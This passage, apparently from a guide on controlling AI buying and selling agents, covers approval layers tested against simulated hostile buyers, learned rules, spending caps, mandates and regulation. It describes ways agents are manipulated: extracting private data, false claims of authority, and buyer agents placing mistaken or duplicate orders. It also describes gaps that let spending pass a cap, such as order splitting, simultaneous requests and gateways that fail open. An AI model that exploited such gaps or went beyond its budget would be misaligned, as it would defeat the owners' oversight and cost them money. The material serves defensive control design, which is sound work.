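2. It checks them against hard constraints, such as a minimum price.
3. It checks the proposal against learned rules, which describe failures seen in earlier runs.
4. It approves, revises, blocks or escalates the proposal, and checks any revised version again.

Learned rules can add restrictions but cannot relax a hard constraint. Most of the tests involved an agent that sells things, but a firm could check a buyer's proposals in the same way.

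In the main test, a selling agent negotiated with 50 simulated buyers designed to cause trouble, for example by demanding absurdly low prices or trying to extract private data. With GPT-5.4-mini as the seller, 12% of negotiations ended in a deal without a violation when OCL was not used, compared with 96% when it was.

A separate run with the model Qwen-plus shows which part of OCL made the difference:

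| Arrangement | Negotiations with a violation | Deals without a violation | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% | 3.1 |
| Rules in the seller's instructions only | 98% | 2% | 3.0 |
| OCL that blocks but does not revise | 0% | 60% | 8.5 |
| Full OCL | 0% | 94% | 3.1 |

Blocking offers removed the violations, but revising them saved deals that blocking alone would have lost. When OCL only blocks an offer, the seller has to try again and may run out of rounds. Full OCL can instead raise a price that is below the minimum to the minimum, which doesn't require a model's judgement. In the laptop firm, the equivalent would be to cut the order from 40 machines to 28, the number of people on the payroll, and check it again.

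The violation rates without control overstate the danger. Any price above the buyer's secret maximum of 120 counted as a violation, and the seller's opening price was 180, so some violations may have been ordinary high opening offers. The result of zero violations is also less impressive than it sounds, because the test counted only breaches of the rules that OCL enforced.

ToolGuard, a 2025 system from other researchers, turns a company's written policies into code that checks each use of a tool. When Shi and colleagues ran both systems on the same 50 buyers, neither let a violation through. OCL reached a valid deal in 88% of negotiations and ToolGuard in 92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

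The two setups differed mainly in how they repaired rejected proposals. OCL's fixed calculation produced an acceptable replacement all 75 times. The ToolGuard setup gave the seller's model one chance to revise each rejected proposal, and 74 of 120 revisions passed. OCL was also faster and earned the seller more on average. But the revision step was part of the test setup, not ToolGuard itself, so the comparison is better evidence about repairing proposals by rule than about which product checks them better.

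In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues used narrower hard constraints, which could block a message containing a card number but not a promise to send bank details later. To learn these rules from failures, they instructed the seller to be gullible and had a model propose a rule after each violation. They tested each proposed rule on three hostile and three harmless buyers. To pass, a rule had to catch something, leave no violations in the test and block no additional safe steps.

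Three of the 26 candidate rules passed, counting a rule and its revision as one. All three dealt with privacy, including payments outside the official platform. Most of the others failed because violations still occurred in their tests, and 13 blocked more safe steps than before. Even a sensible rule has no effect if the model applying it doesn't recognise the case. One rejected rule barred the seller from accepting a user's claims of special authority unless the system could verify them. Accepting unverified claims is what went wrong in the newsroom, but the rule stopped no violations in testing.

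With Qwen-plus, the three rules cut the share of hostile negotiations with a violation from 57.0% to 31.1% and blocked nothing in negotiations with harmless buyers. With Claude as the negotiating model, the share fell from 52.8% to 25.0%. Using a rule from all 26 candidates gave Qwen-plus a similar violation rate, 28.9%, but wrongly blocked something in 13.3% of harmless negotiations. Testing rules before adopting them therefore seems worthwhile, although the wrongful blocks with Qwen-plus were spread unevenly across three repeats and the difference could be chance.

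The improvement is real, but many violations remain. The seller was deliberately weak, so the percentages do not measure how often an ordinary agent would misbehave. The three rules also blocked ten safe steps in negotiations with hostile buyers. The same model, Qwen-plus, applied the rules and judged whether they had worked, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes.

The last experiment is closest to the laptop order. An agent bought stock for a simulated shop, and a learned rule rejected any order for a product already on order from the same supplier. Duplicate orders went through in all 12 risky cases without the rule and in none with it. All 12 normal orders still succeeded with the rule in place. The rule had been learned from other products, but each test case covered only one day, and all the risky cases involved the same kind of mistake.

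Ordinary software could enforce this rule by searching the list of undelivered orders, as the researchers' own evaluation did to recognise duplicates. The model's contribution here was to propose the rule. A person might notice that the rule's wording covers only repeat orders from the same supplier, so it could miss a buyer that ordered the laptops again from a different shop.

### What judgement adds to fixed rules

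Simple arithmetic could have caught many of the shops' mistakes. Mona's 6,000 napkins would last 600 days at ten sales a day and one napkin per sale, so a rule capping stock at 60 days' use would have stopped the purchase. A rule rejecting ingredients that no menu item uses would have stopped the canned tomatoes. A model judging these orders could at best give the same answers as the rules, and it would cost more. The same applies to price limits, supplier lists, duplicate orders and invoice matching.

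A judging agent is useful when spotting a problem requires understanding what the words mean. The privacy rules that cut violations under attack relied on a model to recognise a promise to disclose bank details, which a search for card numbers would miss. In the laptop firm, an approver might read "equipment for the design team" and notice that the team consists of contractors. At the café, an approver with a list of the equipment might have asked how anyone would cook the eggs. But if it ran on the same model as Mona, it might have accepted the answer about the oven.

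A fixed rule is also safer than an agent's judgement for unfamiliar kinds of spending. Both agents in Project Vend approved the onion contract. If the firm lists the kinds of commitment its agents may make and sends everything else to the owner, an unusual contract stops automatically. Reviewing these exceptions takes some of the owner's time, so the list needs to cover the routine business.

The fixed rules should therefore run first. The agent may refuse or escalate an order that passes them, but it should never be able to approve one that fails. Then even a buyer or outsider who deceives the agent can't get an order approved that breaks the rules.

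The firm should also measure the agent only on the requests that reach it. Suppose buyers submit 1,000 requests a month, of which 30 are bad, and the rules stop 24 of the bad ones. If the agent catches three of the remaining six, the whole system stops 27 of 30, or 90%, but the agent accounts for only three. Suppose also that the agent checks the 976 requests the rules let through at $0.20 each, and wrongly holds 2% of the 970 good ones, at $20 each in lost time. The agent then costs about $583 a month, or $194 for every bad order it catches. That is worth paying to stop an order of surplus laptops but not an order of napkins, so the firm should let the rules alone decide small purchases.

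## Budgets and hard spending limits

Using fixed rules to decide on small purchases avoids the work of reviewing each one, but small purchases add up. A budget limits the total. Before each payment, software adds the amount to what the agents have already spent and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the limit, whatever the money is for.

An approval protects the firm only if the approver recognises a bad request. A budget works even if nobody recognises the problem, for example because planted text has deceived the buyer or the approver shares the buyer's blind spots. If ten copies of a model make the same mistake at once, they still cannot spend more than the limit.

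Suppose the firm runs ten buyer agents, each making 20 purchases a day with a limit of $500 per purchase. Together they can spend 10 × 20 × $500 = $100,000 a day without exceeding that limit. A shared daily cap of $2,000 would prevent this but still allow $60,000 over a 30-day month, so the firm might add a monthly cap of $10,000.

A shared cap also removes the benefit of splitting a purchase. If any order above $5,000 needs the owner's approval, a buyer can get 40 laptops without it by placing ten $4,800 orders for four laptops each. A rule against splitting orders would catch this only if the software recognised that the orders were related, which is harder when they go to different suppliers. Under the monthly cap of $10,000, the first two orders use $9,600 and the third fails. The cap would also block a sensible order for 28 laptops, so the owner would need to approve a separate budget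 for it.

Money is only one of the things a firm can limit:

| What the limit counts | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $2,000 a day on purchases by the whole team | Harmful actions that cost nothing |
| Computation | $50 a day on running the models | A ruinous order that takes one short request |
| Rate | Five orders an hour | Slow, steady losses |
| Number of actions | A stop after 20 changes of the same kind | A single very large action |

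### Alerts and hard limits

An alert sends a message when spending reaches a set amount but lets the agents continue, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both for monthly spending on its models, and customers can apply them to a whole organisation or a single project. A monthly limit stops requests only if an administrator also switches on the option to enforce it.

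In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer reported that project limits had become notifications only, although the documentation still described them as hard limits. OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the change. The customer had also managed to change a project's limit from an account that, according to the settings page, lacked permission. OpenAI now offers hard limits for projects, but a firm should still test its own limits by setting one very low and checking that requests stop.

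A spending alert is of little use if the money runs out before anyone reads it. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives a monthly spending cap of $500 for customers on its Start tier. The lowest standard rate limits for Claude Opus 5.5 allow 2,000,000 input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and 400,000 output tokens a minute. Using all of that would cost $20 a minute at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the default prices in Anthropic's billing software for models it does not recognise. At that rate, a runaway agent could use up the $500 in 25 minutes, and an alert at 75% would leave about six minutes to react. With an alert but no cap, eight hours overnight would cost $9,600.

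A firm that wants time to react has to set its own lower rate limit. Anthropic also uses ramp limits, which restrict how quickly usage can grow above its recent peak. The laptop firm could do the same with purchases. If its team has never ordered more than $300 worth in an hour, the harness could hold any order that would take the hourly total above $500.

### Gaps in enforcement

OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit because enforcement is not instantaneous. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway between a company's developers and the models that can also let spending exceed a cap. It checks a developer's total before each request but adds the cost only after the response, so several requests sent when the total is just below the cap can all go through and push it over.

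The excess is usually small for model usage, because a single request costs little, but it could be much larger for purchases. Suppose the team has spent $1,600 of its $2,000, and two buyers each submit a $400 order at the same moment. If the software checks both orders before recording either, both go through and the total reaches $2,400. The executor should therefore set the money aside before it pays, and release it only if the payment definitely failed.

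Anthropic's gateway also fails open by default, so a request goes ahead unchecked if the spending database does not respond within two seconds. This keeps developers working during a fault, and an administrator can set the gateway to refuse such requests instead. For payments, refusing until the database is back is safer.

A spending limit may also miss some of what the agents do. Anthropic notes that a limit on a customer's default workspace might not count or stop some usage, including sessions of Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, although the limit on the whole organisation does cover them. The gateway closes two other gaps by charging for requests that the user cancels partway and never treating an unrecognised model as free.

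### Passing a budget down a team

An agent that can create subagents must not be able to create money for them. If a parent agent has a budget of B, has spent S and has set aside R for its existing subagents, a new subagent can receive at most:

B − S − R

Suppose the owner gives a lead agent $2,000. The lead spends $200 and gives two subagents $800 each, leaving at most $200 for a third. If one of the first two finishes after spending $500, its unused $300 goes back to the lead, which then has $500 available. The team's total spending cannot exceed the original $2,000, however many levels of agents it has.

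This fails if each subagent inherits its parent's limit. With a $2,000 limit, the lead and two subagents could spend $6,000 in total, and each further subagent would add $2,000. Administrators can make a similar mistake with Anthropic's gateway if they misread a group cap as a shared limit. The cap applies to each member separately, so $100 a day for a group of ten contractors permits $1,000 a day. By contrast, Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes a monthly cap on a shared balance, which covers all the work Claude does in a company's Slack channels.

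Some systems let the limits for individual projects or workspaces add up to more than the organisation's total limit. Opper, a service for calling AI models, requires each project's cap to be no larger than the organisation's budget and counts all project spending towards that budget. Anthropic likewise applies its organisation-wide limits even if the workspace limits add up to more. This lets a project use money that others aren't using, but one runaway project can use up everybody's budget. Setting money aside for each subagent would prevent that.

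### How agents behave under a budget

Agents seem to use a budget better when they can see how much is left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) studied web-search agents with a limit on the number of tool calls. Raising the limit alone did not improve their performance, which soon levelled off because the agents did not know how much budget remained. A small add-on that continuously showed them their budget let them benefit from a higher limit. A fuller system, BATS, also adjusted how the agents planned and checked their work as the budget ran down. Both methods achieved better results for a given cost, counting both tool calls and the text that the models processed.

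The study examined how to get more out of a limited number of searches. It didn't test whether agents would respect a spending limit that stood in the way of their task. A firm should show its buyers the remaining budget because it helps them plan, but the executor should still enforce the limit.

The refusal message also matters, because an agent that sees only "payment failed" may try again or look for another card. Anthropic's gateway shows the user which limit applied and when it resets, and marks the request as one that software should not retry.

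### Overspending in practice

Anthropic warns that without limits for each developer, "one runaway agent fleet" could spend everything an organisation has committed to pay. That warning is hypothetical. The Andon Labs trials provide actual cases, though they involved selling as well as buying.

During the one-dollar "Happy Hour", for example, a budget that counted only payments would have shown no problem until the agent started buying the goods it had promised. A budget should therefore count each commitment when the agent makes it, at the most the firm might have to pay. A $100-a-month subscription with a one-year minimum would use $1,200 of the budget on the first day.

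### Cards and signed mandates

If an agent finds a way to pay by card outside the firm's own software, a spending limit set in that software won't apply, but one enforced by the card issuer will. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, reports that the payments processor FIS has called for virtual cards made for agents, with spending limits and lists of permitted merchants. If the laptop firm gave its executor such a card with a $2,000 limit, a thief who copied the number could spend no more than that, and only at the permitted merchants.

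The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists several launches in March and April 2026, including programmes from Visa, Stripe and UnionPay. American Express's programme included the first purchase protection for agents from a card network. Such protection can move a loss from the customer to somebody else, whereas a spending limit reduces the loss.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, addresses the problem that existing payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. When the user is absent, the laptop purchase might go like this:

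1. The buyer drafts an open mandate, which sets limits without naming an exact order: up to 28 laptops at no more than $1,300 each, from an approved supplier, by tomorrow.
2. The owner reads and signs it in an interface that must not rely on a language model.
3. The buyer chooses 28 laptops at $1,200 each, and the supplier signs the details of that order.
4. The buyer signs a closed mandate for exactly that order and presents it with the open one.
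5. The supplier checks the order against the owner's limits. The company that holds the payment details checks the payment before releasing them.

AP2 uses linked mandates for the order and the payment, and requires deterministic software to do all the checking, so an agent cannot get past the checks by persuasion. Hashes reveal any change to the order after signing, and the signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute.

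AP2 divides authority among roles much as a company does, but one organisation may play several or even all of them. Under the protocol's rules, the shopping agent should not reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. Because AP2 also treats that agent as a potential attacker, a firm should make sure that whoever holds its payment details also refuses such reuse.

A firm that uses mandates still needs a shared budget, because ten open mandates for $500 each allow $5,000 of spending unless something else limits the total. The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover how one shopping agent delegates mandates to another, so the firm's own software has to pass budgets from agent to agent.

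### Limits that customers set

In October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles for customers who shop through AI assistants (Walmart, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), customers can approve every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a limit they choose. Rijo (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, gives $50 and $100 as example limits and reports that agents never see the customer's card number.

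Hiding the card number from an agent keeps it from using the card at another shop, where Walmart's limit would not apply. A customer who sets a $100 limit should check whether it covers each order or their total, because 20 orders at $100 come to $2,000.

### The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026, setting out its expectations for agents to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. A company offering such an agent must work out which of those activities need authorisation, and calling itself a technology provider does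 not exempt it.

Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible even if somebody else built the agent. They must show that they understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and which controls can manage those risks in real time. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, adds that the FCA wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

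The guidance also covers firms that deal with other people's agents. A bank should be able to establish whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, notes that firms must also decide whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls. A signed mandate would help a bank establish consent and permission, but not decide whether to accept such payments.

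It is less clear who pays when an agent exceeds its limit. The law firm Freshfields (2026) called this a central question and suggested that regulators might borrow from the UK's rules on customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster. Under those rules, the payment company that sent the money must in most cases reimburse the consumer, up to £85,000, and the company that received it bears half the cost. If regulators took the same approach to agents, payment companies would have a strong financial reason to enforce customers' limits. But the comparison may not hold, because an agent misreading its instructions is different from a customer being deceived by a fraudster.

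### What spending limits leave open

A purchase can fit the budget and still be unauthorised. If the owner sets aside $48,000 for laptops, the budget does not stop the firm from spending $14,400 of it on the 12 surplus machines. A thief who learns the limits can also stay below them. With a monthly cap of $10,000, the firm could lose $10,000 every month until somebody reads the records. The cap makes the loss predictable, but an approver or a later check must find the cause to end it.

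A spending limit would not prevent harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as deleting a customer database or emailing the payroll file to a stranger. A limit on the number of actions helps when harm builds up through many small steps, but not against a sudden deletion like the one at PocketOS. Irreversible actions therefore need an approval gate even when they are free.

Stopping at a limit can also cause damage. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt live services. If an agent moving 1,000 customer records to a new system reaches its limit after 600, staff have to work with two incomplete systems until somebody raises the limit or the next month begins. The harness could reduce this risk by comparing a task's estimated cost with the remaining budget before starting the task, and by refusing new tasks once the team has used, say, 75% of its budget. The firm should also reserve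 some money for undoing mistakes, since returning the 12 surplus laptops would cost $2,160.

If the buyers and the approver share an account, a buyer stuck in a loop can use up the month's computing allowance and stop the approver from working. Every purchase that needs the approver, even an urgent one, would then be refused if the gate fails closed, or go through unchecked if it fails open. Anthropic's workspace limits can prevent this. In its example, an organisation that can process 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. The laptop firm could put its buyers in the restricted workspace and the approver in another, and split the monthly budget in a similar way.
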